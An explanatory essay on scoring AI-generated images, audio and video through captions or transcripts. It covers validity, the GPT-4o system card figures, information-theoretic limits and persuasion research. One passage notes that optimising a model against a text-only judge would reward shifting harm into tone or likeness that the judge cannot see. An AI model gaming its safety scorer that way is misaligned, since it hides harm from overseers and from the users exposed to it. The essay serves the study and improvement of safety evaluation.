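# Scoring images, audio and video through text: does captioning preserve what safety evaluations measure?

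## How non-text outputs are scored through text, and what the scores should mean

A safety evaluation of a generative AI model tests how often the model produces harmful material. A tester sends the model a set of prompts, collects the outputs and has a person or another model rate each one. When the outputs are text, a second language model routinely grades them against written criteria. This method does not apply directly to speech, images or video, so many evaluators first convert those outputs into a transcript or caption and then grade that text.

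The converter is the model or person that turns the image, sound or video into text, and the judge is the model or person that assigns the safety score. In text-based scoring the judge reads only the converter's text, whereas in direct scoring it receives the original. The construct is the property that the score should reflect, which here is how harmful an output is to the person who sees or hears it. When the output is speech, the judge may have only a line of text, without the voice that person hears.

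### From output to failure rate

Suppose a tester plays a voice assistant a recording in which a man says that he has stopped taking his heart tablets and feels fine. The assistant's output is a spoken answer, "You should talk to your doctor before you stop." A speech recogniser, the converter, transcribes it. A language model, the judge, receives the transcript with a rubric, say a scale from 1 for harmless to 5 for severely harmful, and returns a 1. The tester has already set 3 or more as a failure. If 35 of 500 such answers fail, the tester publishes a failure rate of 7 percent, or a safety score of 0.93. The answer gets the same score whether the assistant spoke it kindly or with a sneer, because the transcript is the same.

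An image goes through the same chain, but the result depends more on the converter. Suppose a tester asks an image generator for a fight outside a bar. A captioning model describes the picture as "Two men fighting on a pavement at night, one of them on the ground." The judge scores this caption 2 out of 5 on a rubric for graphic violence. The caption leaves out the fallen man's face, which the picture shows badly cut and in close detail. A speech recogniser has a fixed target, the words in the recording, whereas a captioner has to select from everything in the picture. The rubric doesn't affect that selection unless the tester writes it into the captioner's instructions.

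### Why evaluators convert

Evaluators convert non-text outputs to text mostly because the tools for scoring text already exist. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which describes the tests and safeguards for the company's first speech-to-speech model, says that conversion let the company reuse existing datasets and grading tools, "greatly expanding our set of usable evaluations". Using the same grader for the written and spoken versions of a test also makes the two scores look comparable. Text is also cheaper to store, search and grade than audio or video.

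The alternative is human raters, who are slow and hard to standardise. *WildSpeech-Bench* (2025), a test of speech models, uses automatic scoring because manual evaluation is difficult to reproduce. Human raters also have to look at the material. In *VPA-Guard*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a test of harmful video generation. To protect their annotators, they removed needlessly graphic source images, warned people in advance, let them pause or quit at any time and had them work together instead of alone. Somebody who reads "one of them on the ground" is spared most of the graphic detail because the text leaves it out, but this also means that information is lost.

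### What a valid score would be

The vocabulary for what can go wrong comes from educational and psychological testing. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score in a particular way for a particular use. It is a property of the interpretation rather than the score, so a transcript score can be a valid measure of whether a voice model gives instructions for making a weapon but a poor measure of whether its spoken replies are suitable for a frightened child.

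Two faults undermine validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the score misses part of what it should measure. In the bar fight example, the rubric covers graphic violence, but the caption omits the cut face, which is the graphic part. Construct-irrelevant variance means that the score changes for reasons unrelated to what it should measure. If a captioner labels a cordless drill as a gun, the judge's score rises although the picture is harmless. Any change in scores caused by switching captioners on the same images is also construct-irrelevant.

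Omissions in a caption often make an output look safer, but they can also make it look worse, as when a caption of a stage murder leaves out the theatre curtain around it. A larger test set doesn't reduce either error. Captioning ten thousand images gives a more precise estimate of the average caption score, but that average may still be the wrong quantity to measure.

### The GPT-4o evaluation

OpenAI's 2024 GPT-4o system card is an early case of a developer describing the method in some detail. GPT-4o is a single network that handles text, images and sound. To test its spoken behaviour, OpenAI converted the prompts from its existing written safety tests to audio with Voice Engine, its speech synthesiser. GPT-4o answered in speech, and a rule-based classifier made for text graded the transcript. OpenAI's general policy was to "score only the textual content of the model output", except where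 the audio itself needed evaluation, as in tests for voice cloning.

The card's two main measures are "not unsafe", the share of replies that the classifier did not find unsafe, and "not over-refuse", the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse. Text scored 0.95 and audio 0.93 on "not unsafe", and text scored 0.81 and audio 0.82 on "not over-refuse". OpenAI concluded that refusals carried over strongly from text to speech. A second table, in an appendix, gives different figures from what OpenAI says is the same procedure. There, text scored 0.99 and audio 1.0 on "not unsafe", and text scored 0.89 and audio 0.91 on "not over-refuse". OpenAI does not explain the difference, and in the appendix audio scores slightly higher than text on safety instead of slightly lower.

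These numbers show that, on this test, GPT-4o mostly continued to refuse when requests were spoken, which a model trained to refuse in writing might not have done. A transcript is nearly enough to measure over-refusal, since refusals are expressed in words.

Of every hundred audio replies, 93 had transcripts that passed. The table doesn't show how many of those 93 a listener would have found harmful because of the voice. It could be anywhere from none to all of them, though I guess it would be few in this particular test set.

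The prompts came from text evaluations, so they lean towards harms conveyed by words, such as instructions for illegal acts. A refusal to give such instructions is harmless in nearly any tone. The result is therefore limited, because the test set has few cases where the voice itself could cause harm.

The two-point gap is also hard to interpret. The model may really have behaved a little worse in speech, the synthesiser may have garbled some prompts, or the transcripts may contain errors. The difference may also be chance, since the table has neither sample sizes nor margins of error. The measure also differs from its description. In the appendix, OpenAI defines "not unsafe" by whether the model produces unsafe audio output, but the classifier received only the transcript.

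OpenAI acknowledged three limitations. Two concern the prompts: the synthesiser handles equations and code poorly, and synthetic speech may not represent the intonation, background noise and cross-talk of real users. The third is that generated audio can have properties that text does not capture, such as background noises, sound effects or an unexpected voice. In rare cases during testing, the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice, and a transcript of such a reply could look ordinary.

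For that problem OpenAI scored the sound directly, using a classifier that compares the voice in the output with the approved preset voices. In English the classifier had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.0, which means 96 percent of its alarms were right and it missed no deviations in the test. OpenAI also measured how persuasive the audio was to listeners, in a study with more than 3,800 participants. The model's audio clips shifted opinions 78 percent as much as human recordings did, a result that, like the classifier's, could not have come from a transcript.

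Most of the remaining safeguards had the same limitation as the evaluation. In the live product, OpenAI ran its text moderation model over transcripts of what the user and the model said. A harm that doesn't show up in the words would pass both the pre-release test and this filter. However, OpenAI did restrict erotic and violent speech, partly because hearing it may affect people more than reading the same words.

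### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The GPT-4o tests used two conversions that later work often confuses. Voice Engine converted the inputs by reading written prompts aloud, and transcripts converted the outputs by standing in for the model's spoken replies. If the input conversion is faulty, the model answers a different question from the one intended. Only a faulty output conversion affects whether the score measures the harm in the output, because the judge then grades a different answer from the one a listener would hear.

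*RedVox* (2026), a study of safety and fairness in speech models across languages, is an example of the first kind. Its judge, GPT-5.5, receives the model's response and the user's input, with a transcript replacing the recording if the user spoke. The judge labels the response safe, controversial or unsafe. The transcript omits the user's tone of voice, which may matter for deciding whether the response was suitable, but nothing in the response itself is lost.

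Transcripts are still commonly used to score spoken outputs, at least in tests of general quality. *MedSonor* (2026), a paper on clinical audio, reprints the judge's instructions from the widely used test VoiceBench, under which the judge rates a reply from 1 to 5 using transcripts of the user's speech and the model's. In *WildSpeech-Bench*, the recogniser Whisper transcribes each spoken reply three times, GPT-4o mini scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the scores are averaged. Averaging reduces the effect of random transcription errors, but all three transcripts leave out tone of voice. A separate automatic measure covers acoustic quality, but speech that sounds clear and natural can still have a cruel tone.

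Other work compares the two kinds of scoring. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), judges rate spoken replies once from the raw audio and once from transcripts, to which the evaluators add any available tags for ambient sounds or paralinguistic cues (what a voice conveys besides its words). *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes the same comparison for safety. Its main lesson is that the judge model, the medium it receives, the source of the transcript and the prompt together determine the result, so naming only the judge does not describe the measurement.

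Developers' own documents are not as clear on this point as they should be. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers a newer generation of voice models, introduces "voice-native" evaluations built from synthetic speech and recordings that users agreed to share. These are better inputs than text tests read aloud. On the recordings, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.96 for self-harm, up from 0.89 for its predecessor, and 0.82 for emotional reliance, down from 0.88, a drop that OpenAI calls statistically insignificant. But OpenAI writes only that it transcribes the users' audio, generates the model's response and evaluates that response. It does not say whether the judge hears the reply or reads it. This omission is serious for emotional reliance, because a warm or pleading voice is an obvious way to encourage it. Human red teamers, who probe a model for failures, did cover child-coded voices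 and impersonation, but the card has no scores for either.

Image generators have moved further towards direct scoring. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a multimodal safety model that checks the finished picture before the user sees it. On prompts designed to produce forbidden images, unsafe pictures got past the whole system in 1.09 percent of cases for one version of the generator and 1.41 percent for the other. Those rates depend on an automated evaluation to judge which of the unblocked pictures were unsafe. OpenAI says the evaluation's labels may contain errors, and does not describe what input the labeller receives. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists newer cards for both product lines, GPT-Live-1.1 and ChatGPT Images 2.6.

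For video, Sun and colleagues use direct scoring throughout. A multimodal model rates each generated video for harm on a five-point scale, with 0 for a refusal, and they compare its ratings with those of three human experts who used the same rubric. The model also rates the input image, the text prompt and the two in combination. The root mean square of these three ratings, divided by five, determines the weight of the video's rating in the final score, which has a scale of about ten points. When the inputs look mild, each point in the video's rating is worth two points in the final score, so if a converter caused the judge to miss one point of harm, the final score would be two points too low.

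OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes safety models that check the video generator's output frames, transcripts of its audio and written descriptions of its scenes. This is live moderation, not evaluation, but it shows that a developer can check both the original output and text derived from it. Checking the descriptions can catch something that a check of single frames missed.

Sometimes the text in an image is all an evaluation needs to grade. To test whether ChatGPT Images 2.5 could help with biological or cyber attacks, OpenAI had the model draw pictures containing its working and a final answer, then graded only the final answer, using the criteria from the original text tests. The aim was to measure whether the model could give the correct answer. Colour, layout and style don't affect that, so converting the picture to text would lose nothing important as long as the answer was copied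 correctly.

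## When a description carries enough information to judge harm

A text description of an output is sufficient if its reader would learn nothing more about the harm from the original. A correctly copied final answer meets this standard, but most captions and transcripts leave something out, and whether the omission matters depends on the harm.

### The condition for sufficiency

Let X be the output, C the converter's text, and Y the harm label that trained raters would give after seeing or hearing X. The text C is sufficient for Y if

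P(Y | X, C) = P(Y | C)

The left side is the probability of each label given both the output and the text, and the right side is the probability given only the text. The equation uses probabilities because raters disagree. If four out of five raters would call a picture harmful, an ideal reader with a sufficient caption could also give that label a probability of 80 percent.

Suppose a captioner describes 100 different pictures as "Two men fighting on a pavement at night", and 30 of them show injuries that raters would call harmful. Someone who reads only the caption can say no more than that the picture has a 30 percent chance of being harmful, while someone who looks at the picture will nearly always know whether it is. The caption is true of all 100 pictures, but it is insufficient for judging harm because the harmful and harmless pictures are described in the same words.

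### What conversion cannot do

Information theory puts a number on this loss. The mutual information I(Y;X) is the amount by which knowing the output reduces uncertainty about the harm label. Its usual unit is the bit, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The data processing inequality is

I(Y;C) ≤ I(Y;X)

In words, the text cannot carry more information about the harm than the output it came from. The proof adds up the information in X and C together in two different orders:

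I(Y;X) + I(Y;C | X) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;X | C)

If the converter makes C from X alone, the text adds nothing for someone who already has the output, so the second term on the left is zero. What remains is

I(Y;X) − I(Y;C) = I(Y;X | C)

The right side is how much a person who has read the text could still learn from the output. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the text is sufficient. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) uses the same difference for speech and calls it the "acoustic surplus". A task with almost no surplus is "text-sufficient".

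The assumption that C comes from X alone fails if the converter also receives something else that bears on the harm, such as the user's prompt. The text may then carry information about the harm that the picture lacks. For example, a captioner given the prompt "make my ex-wife look drunk" can write "an edited picture of the user's ex-wife", which nobody could learn from the pixels. A captioner's general knowledge doesn't break the assumption, because a model that recognises a head of state is still applying a rule it learned earlier to the picture.

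A similar inequality holds for error rates. Let ε(X) be the lowest error rate any judge could reach from the original, and ε(C) the lowest from the text. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove that for yes-or-no labels ε(C) is never below ε(X). This is because an ideal judge with the original could run the converter itself and read the result. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) illustrates the loss of information with a function that drops minus signs. If the harmful cases have the value −3 and the harmless ones +3, both become 3 and no judge can separate them.

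A small loss of information has a limited effect on accuracy. *Information Theoretic Feature Transformation Learning for Brain Interfaces* (2019) gives a standard bound for yes-or-no labels, under which the lowest achievable error rate is at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits. If a caption leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty about whether the content is harmful, the best possible judge would be wrong at most 5 percent of the time.

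A caption can lose information without making a yes-or-no verdict less accurate. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) show in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* that the lowest possible error rate is the same for captions as for the original outputs when no caption could describe both an output that is probably harmful and one that is probably harmless. This condition is weaker than sufficiency. For example, if a tester counts every score of 3 or more as a failure, captions that blur the difference between 4 and 5 don't change the failure rate, but they do distort the average severity score.

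### Sufficient for which harm?

Whether a captioner preserves enough information depends on the construct being measured. The caption "A soldier points a rifle at a woman in a crowded street" is enough to decide whether the picture shows a weapon, but not whether it looks like a real news photograph, which matters if the worry is deception. That depends on the light, the grain, the shape of the hands and perhaps a press agency's mark in the corner. The caption mentions none of these and could equally describe a watercolour.

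Whether a description is sufficient to judge harm also depends on which outputs are tested. If an image generator produces only cartoons, none of its pictures looks like a news photograph, so the captions don't need to record whether they do. The word-based prompts in OpenAI's GPT-4o evaluation probably made its transcripts close to sufficient likewise, but transcripts could be badly inadequate for testing a companion app whose users are lonely.

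*Read Before You Use* (2026), a study of how vision-language models use stored images, shows how a good general description can fail on a particular question. The experiment replaced the images in 245 stored memories with captions. All the images had contained enough information to answer a question, but only 60.8 percent of the memories still did with captions from GPT-4o mini, and 67.3 percent with captions from Qwen3-VL-4B. In one case, the question depended on some dates on a whiteboard being crossed out, and the captions omitted this. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found smaller losses of 9.2 to 16.4 percent for strong proprietary models. The questions in both studies were about facts in pictures, not harm, so the results are indirect evidence for safety scoring, as are those of the other experiments in this section.

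### Conversion loss and judge error

The results on lowest achievable error concern the best possible judge. A real judge also fails to use some of what it receives, and it may fail less with text than with pixels or sound. The errors of the two methods break down like this:

Text-based error = ε(X) + conversion loss + text judge's shortfall

Direct error = ε(X) + direct judge's shortfall

Conversion loss is ε(C) − ε(X), the increase in the lowest achievable error when text C replaces the original X. A judge's shortfall is how far its actual error exceeds the lowest error its input allows. Scoring from text is more accurate whenever it reduces the judge's shortfall by more than the conversion loss.

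Discarding information can improve a classifier in theory as well as in practice. Turgeman and Tirer study a classifier that learns to separate two overlapping groups of points from a limited number of examples. They prove that discarding some of the dimensions, while keeping the direction that separates the groups, lowers a close approximation of the classifier's error. With ten examples per group, 1,000 measurements per point, and group centres one standard deviation either side of the midpoint, their formula gives an error of about 45 percent. Using only 100 measurements lowers it to about 35 percent, while a classifier that knew the groups' true distributions would be wrong 16 percent of the time. The benefit depends on keeping the direction that separates the groups, which a plain transcript discards if the harm is in the speaker's tone of voice.

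Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define usable information as how much an input improves the predictions of the best model in a given family, so the amount depends on the reader. Their example is an encrypted message, which in principle holds everything the plain message does but is almost useless to a reader who can't break the code. Decrypting it increases the usable information. As *Data Checklist* (2024) points out, this doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the processing makes existing information easier to use without creating any. Captioning is partly like decryption, since it puts the contents of a picture into a form that a language model reads well. Unlike decryption, captioning can't be reversed, so one caption can increase the usable information about weapons while destroying the information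 about likeness.

The shortfall of multimodal judges can be large. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced some of the words in 1,516 exam questions with pictures of the same things. Accuracy fell for all 42 models tested, by 4.2 to 47.4 percentage points and by 19.6 on average. Models built for step-by-step reasoning lost 10.1 points on average, against 25.5 for the others. The study included only questions that a model could still answer when captions replaced the pictures, so lost information is unlikely to explain the drop. That selection makes the study a good test of judge shortfall, but it also means the results don't show how often captions lose something important.

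A model may also read an image correctly and still use its content poorly. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B transcribed text from images almost perfectly but used it differently from the same text typed in. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, trace much of this problem to models reasoning less when the input is an image. InternVL3-8B, a small model, solved 42.53 percent of a set of school mathematics problems shown as images, but 87.87 percent when it first transcribed each image and then worked from its own transcript. The same two steps lowered GPT-5.2's score from 96.51 to 68.16 percent, and several models scored zero on a programming test after transcription, probably because it removed the indentation. Conversion helped when the model was weak with images and the text kept the information the task required.

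The pattern is similar for speech. Billa compared four speech models with pipelines in which a recogniser transcribes the audio and a language model reads the transcript. When recognising emotion in dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, the strongest pipeline scored 51.8 percent from the transcript alone, while the three open speech models scored between 30.2 and 43.6. Tests of the internals of two of these open models found information about pitch and loudness in their final layers, but removing it from one of them, Ultravox, lowered its accuracy on emotion by only about three points. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 68.1 percent on sarcasm against the pipeline's 60.0, so at least one model made good use of the voice.

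Giving a judge the audio doesn't guarantee that it will account for how the voice sounds. In *ParaPairAudioBench*, Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026) had audio judges compare 5,175 pairs of recordings on qualities such as style, emphasis and apparent age, and the judges trailed humans by an average of 32 percentage points. *ParaS2S* (2025) got better agreement with human scores from a text judge that also received labels and descriptions of the voices.

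This advantage for text may not last. In *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026), Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had a gap between text and speech of 3.1 percent on ordinary tests and 19.7 percent on tests that need more reasoning, while a model with a redesigned speech input had an average gap of only 0.7 percent on the ordinary tests. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two speech models overtook their transcript pipelines after special training, scoring 76.84 percent against 75.55 and 79.80 percent against 73.40. If a tester chose text because the direct judge was poor, the comparison is worth repeating when a better direct judge comes out.

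### A thousand outputs

Comparing judges by accuracy can hide differences between them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs are harmful. In 100 of these, the harm is in content that the text includes, such as instructions for a poison. In the other 100, it is in a tone of voice or a real person's likeness, which the text leaves out. A perfect text judge finds the first 100 and raises no false alarms. A direct judge finds 140 of the 200 but wrongly flags 80 harmless outputs.

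| | Text judge | Direct judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs found, of 200 | 100 | 140 |
| Harmful outputs missed | 100 | 60 |
| Harmless outputs flagged, of 800 | 0 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 86% |
| Reported failure rate (true rate 20%) | 10% | 22% |

The text judge is more accurate, but it misses all the harm that depends on tone or likeness. Its error is entirely conversion loss, so a more capable language model reading the same texts would still miss the same 100 outputs. The direct judge's error is all shortfall, which a better model could reduce. Only 100 of the 200 harmful outputs involve stated content, so at least 40 of those the direct judge found must involve tone or likeness.

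Correcting for chance agreement doesn't reveal how much information the texts lose. Cohen's kappa, which makes that correction, is 0.62 for the text judge and 0.58 for the direct judge. But the originals hold 0.72 bits of information about harm per output and the texts only 0.27, so a judge can be 90 percent accurate even when more than half of the information is lost.

The accuracy also depends on the mix of harms in the validation set. If 190 of the 200 harmful outputs had involved stated content and 10 had involved tone or likeness, the text judge would have scored 99 percent while still missing all 10 tone and likeness cases. Test sets adapted from written evaluations are likely to have a similar mix.

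Scoring only the text can also make a model appear safer when its failure rate hasn't changed. Suppose a developer's next model produces 1,000 outputs, 50 with harmful content and 150 with a harmful tone or likeness. The true failure rate is still 20 percent, but the text-based rate falls from 10 percent to 5. Training the model to lower the text-based rate would reward shifting harm from content to tone or likeness.

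Overall agreement with human raters is therefore weak evidence that a text-based safety score is valid. Testers need to know what share of harmful outputs the text judge finds for each kind of harm, which here is 100 percent for one kind and 0 percent for the other. The raters also have to see or hear the originals. If they read the same texts as the judge, they can agree with it on every output, and nobody will notice what the converter removed.

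### The disaster images of 2023

An early experiment seemed to show that captions can hold more information than the pictures they describe. In *Image Captioners Sometimes Tell More Than Images They See*, Udo and Koshinaka (2023) trained standard image classifiers on photographs of disasters from social media, and a text classifier, BERT, on captions of those photographs. One task was to name the type of disaster from seven options, and the other was to grade the damage as severe, mild, or little to none.

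The text classifier's accuracy depended heavily on the captioner. It identified 42.40 percent of disaster types correctly with a basic captioner, 71.14 percent with the stronger BLIP, and 85.28 percent with CLIP Interrogator, which adds matching phrases to a caption from a list of about 100,000. The best image classifier got 76.48 percent. On damage, the text classifier's lead was much smaller, with 78.67 percent against 76.84 percent.

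The title can't be literally true, since the captions came from the pictures alone. The better explanation is that the image classifiers were small networks, while the captioner drew on models trained on huge collections of images and text, so it could identify a "collapsed building" where a small network could not. In the terms used above, the captions reduced the shortfall by more than they lost. Averaging the outputs of an image classifier and a text classifier often worked better than using either alone, which suggests that each picked up something the other missed.

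The models are now very old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current judges. Newer captioners support harder tasks. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), a text-only model answered more than 75 percent of visual reasoning questions from captions. Udo and Koshinaka's caution that disaster scenes are relatively easy to describe, while a human face would not be, still applies, and many harms involving a person's likeness depend on the face.

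### Whether a longer caption is enough

A long enough text can hold all the information in a digital image, but a judge may still be unable to use it. An image is a finite list of numbers, so a converter could print every one and lose nothing about any harm. But a language model is very unlikely to find a wounded face in a million printed pixel values. As with the encrypted message, the failure would come from the judge's inability to interpret the text, not from information lost in conversion.

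Ordinary captions are much shorter than that. *Making Language the Low-Rate Code of Vision* (Gong and Gong, 2026) estimates that a thirty-word caption carries about 144 bits (100 nats), while its compact code for a 256 by 256 pixel image takes about 3,600 bits (2,500 nats). *SLIM* (2025) reports an average of 367 bits for compressed captions of images with four times as many pixels. At Gong and Gong's estimate of bits per word, a caption would need 750 words to match the compact code, and a faithful copy of the image takes several times more information.

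A yes-or-no harm label holds at most one bit, and a thirty-word caption can hold many times that, so preserving the label depends on which information the caption includes. Gong and Gong prove that a code can be the best possible for reproducing pixels at every length even though its first half contains nothing about what a caption would mention. Similarly, a captioner can write 500 accurate words about the furniture, the weather and the clothes but omit the feature that makes a picture cruel.

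Chen, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes for Good Image Captions?*, build this choice into a definition. They borrow the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data while keeping what a task needs, and define the best caption as the one that maximises

I(C;T) − β H(C)

Here T is the information in the image that matters for the task, H(C) is the entropy of the caption, which grows with its length and variety, and β sets the penalty for length. Computing T requires giving each unit of meaning in the image a weight between 0 and 1 for its importance. A captioner for an online shop would give a coat's fabric a high weight and the wearer's expression almost none. A captioner for safety scoring needs different weights for each harm, and there is no reason to expect general-purpose captioners to have learned them. Lowering β allows longer captions but doesn't correct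 wrong weights.

Longer captions can also be worse because they leave more room for invented content, which Chen and colleagues count as an error along with missing content. In their test on 5,000 questions about images, detailed captions from one model led to fewer correct answers than single-sentence captions from a stronger one. *SDGIC* (2025), a paper on image compression, likewise warns that over-detailed descriptions may add noise, and limits its captions to fewer than 20 words.

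Some properties are hard to capture in a description of any practical length. *Toward Textual Transform Coding* (Weissman, 2023) proposes storing pictures as text, and gives the example of a laughing woman with a shaved head, hoop earrings and a green shirt. An image generator can draw a plausible picture from that description, which may be enough if the viewer cares mainly about the story in the picture. But the description fits many women, so a judge who reads it can't tell whether the picture shows a particular woman who never agreed to appear in it. Weissman points out that a text of k bits reveals at most k bits about the image, and counts this as a gain for privacy, but the same limit is a problem for a judge looking for likenesses used without consent.

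A tester can get around much of this by telling the captioner what to look for, such as whether the picture shows an injury, whether the face resembles a real person, or whether the picture could pass for a photograph. The caption can then be short, even the single word "harmful" if the captioner is always right. But at that point the captioner is judging the original image, and its mistakes are those of a direct judge. The tester therefore has to check its answers against those of people who saw the picture, as with any direct judge, even though a text-only model gives the final score.

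## Harms that depend on seeing or hearing the output

Whether a written description shares the harm of the original output depends on what makes the original harmful. A complete description of a dangerous recipe still tells the reader how to make it, but a description of a forged passport is harmless because nobody can cross a border with it. An output can be harmful because of what it states or depicts, its effect on the person who sees or hears it, its resemblance to a real person or a genuine record, or what it lets someone do. Many outputs are harmful in more than one of these ways. For example, a fake video of a politician confessing to a crime makes a false claim and also resembles a real person.

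### Where the harm lies

An accurate description usually keeps what an output states or depicts, such as instructions, slurs, false claims or the presence of a weapon. For example, a transcript of spoken instructions is as easy to follow as the speech. The hard cases depend on what the recipient knows. Suppose an image generator makes a birthday card that shows a brick house with a green door above the words "See you soon". For a woman who lives in that house and has fled a violent husband, the card is a threat. A captioner could describe every part of the card correctly without conveying the threat, but a judge who looked at the card would miss it too.

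Gore, sexual content and threatening voices do harm through their effect on the person who sees or hears them. A description of them may have a weaker, stronger or different kind of effect. For example, a companion app might tell a user, "I know you're on your own tonight." This could be comforting in one voice and frightening in another, and a description of the voice as low and slow would fit both.

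A description can name the person or document that an output resembles, but it doesn't reproduce the likeness. For example, a cloned voice might leave a mother the message "Mum, it's me, I've lost my purse." The transcript matches what her real daughter might say. A trained rater who has never heard the daughter can't recognise the likeness from the audio either, so even a reference rating requires a real recording of her for comparison.

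Other outputs are harmful because of what they let someone do. A forged payslip can help a tenant deceive a landlord in a way that a written description of it can't. But a written procedure may be as useful as a diagram of the same steps. A fake parking notice with a QR code that leads to a fraudulent payment page is harder to judge. The harmful link is encoded in the pattern of squares, which a caption would probably just call "a QR code". Someone looking at the notice can't tell where the code leads either, so the judge would have to scan it.

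### Pictures and descriptions of injuries

Courts often have to decide whether jurors should see photographs of an injury or only hear it described. Psychologists have studied the difference with mock jurors, who read about a case and give a verdict. Their experiments compare a picture with a description of the same thing, though they measure emotions and verdicts and so are indirect evidence about safety scores.

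In *The Impact of Gruesome Photographs on Mock Jurors' Emotional Responses*, Salerno and Phalen (2020) gave 211 people a summary of a real lawsuit in which a guardrail severed a driver's leg. Everyone read the details of the injury, and some also saw a photograph of the severed leg. Those who saw it reported more disgust. The more disgusted jurors were more likely to find the guardrail's manufacturer liable, even though both sides agreed on how the driver lost his leg. These jurors also agreed more with evidence for the driver that had nothing to do with the injury. The photograph didn't change how much money jurors awarded him.

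More graphic wording may not close the gap. *Gruesome evidence* varied both the words and the pictures. A check confirmed that the gruesome descriptions came across as intended, yet they raised neither negative emotion nor ratings of guilt. Photographs raised both, whichever description accompanied them. An earlier experiment by David Bright and Jane Goodman-Delahunty had a similar result, according to Wisconsin Law Journal's *The grim power of grim evidence* (2007). The amount of verbal detail seemed to make no difference, but only 8.8 percent of jurors who saw no pictures voted to convict, compared with 41.2 percent of those who saw gory ones. Neutral pictures of the crime scene led to a conviction rate of 38.2 percent, so most of the increase came from having pictures at all rather than from gore.

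It is also unclear which features of a picture matter. ASU News' *ASU professor looks at impact of color photos in court trials* (2017) describes a 2017 experiment by Salerno in which jurors who saw colour photographs were 2.5 times more likely to convict than those who had only verbal evidence, while black-and-white photographs made no difference. In the guardrail case, however, Salerno and Phalen found no significant difference between colour and black and white. These studies therefore don't show whether a caption meant to record everything that makes a picture disturbing should mention colour.

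Words can also affect people more than pictures do. In *Can situations awaken emotions?*, participants rated sentences about emotional situations and pictures of emotional faces. For fear, the sentences had an average arousal rating of 7.74, compared with 6.04 for the pictures, and were also rated more unpleasant. A sentence about a frightening situation and a picture of a frightened face have different content, so this isn't a fair test of captions. But it shows that a text judge could overestimate an effect as well as underestimate it, for instance if a captioner describes a mildly unsettling picture in dramatic language.

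The gap may be widest for negative material, which is mostly what safety tests cover. Bayer and Schacht (2014), in *Event-related brain responses to emotional words, pictures, and faces*, recorded electrical activity in the brain. Among the words, only positive ones produced emotional effects, but in pictures and faces, negative content had the stronger effects. I would put less weight on this than on the jury experiments because single words are very different from a full caption.

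The medium may also affect why people think something is wrong. *Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)*, which describes films for research on moral judgement, notes that readers have to fill in details that a film supplies, and cites evidence that more abstract thinking goes with less harsh moral judgements. A text judge might therefore give a video the same severity score as someone who watched it, but for a different reason, and the two could then disagree about the next video.

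### Persuasion by voice and video

OpenAI reported no experiment to support its view that erotic or violent speech "may be more evocative or harmful" than the same material in text. Its safeguard against such speech checked a transcript of the user's words for erotic or violent requests, so it didn't measure how evocative the model's voice was either.

People who tested GPT-4o for OpenAI had a similar concern that false information and conspiracy theories might be more persuasive if the model spoke with emotion or emphasis. OpenAI rated the voice mode as low risk for persuasion and the text mode as just above the threshold for medium risk, but the two tests were too different to show that speech persuades less than text.

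OpenAI tested text by measuring how much AI-written articles and chatbots changed opinions on selected political topics, compared with articles by professional writers. The AI material was no more persuasive overall but did better in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI tested voice by measuring changes in hypothetical party preferences, comparing GPT-4o with human recordings and human conversation partners. Spoken conversations with GPT-4o had 65 percent of the effect of conversations with a person. A week later, the effects of GPT-4o's conversations and audio clips were both below 1 percent in size. Neither test had one group read the words that another group heard, so the different ratings don't show what the voice added.

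Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, made that kind of comparison for video. Across two experiments, 7,609 Americans watched political advertisements or popular clips about Covid-19, read transcripts of them, or received no information. Video made people modestly more likely to believe that an event had taken place. Its advantage in changing attitudes and behaviour was only a third as large, according to MIT News' *Is watching believing?*

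According to MIT News, the difference between reading a transcript and receiving nothing was as large as the difference between watching the video and reading its transcript. If so, the transcripts had about half the effect of the videos, although both effects were small. For fake footage, the larger gap in belief matters more, because the main harm is that people think the event happened.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites recent large studies that also found video only slightly more persuasive than text. The format may matter more for health advice. In *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention*, a trial of obesity prevention among Dutch adults, both versions lowered energy intake compared with no advice, but only the video version lowered body mass index.

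There is less evidence on voice. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had people talk with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The experiment had 616 participants, including a control group who only recorded their own views. When the researchers told the model to hold one position or the other, opinions moved towards that position. But no group had the same conversation in writing, and the researchers describe the evidence comparing voice with text agents as sparse.

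*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) tested both text and audio, and language models changed people's beliefs in each. But the audio group had only 24 people, who could also read a transcript during the conversation. The way a voice speaks does seem to matter. *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2024) found that a synthetic voice improved attitudes to a brand when the voice's rhythm and emphasis fitted the information it gave, partly because it seemed more human.

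### FVH-Bench: images that do something

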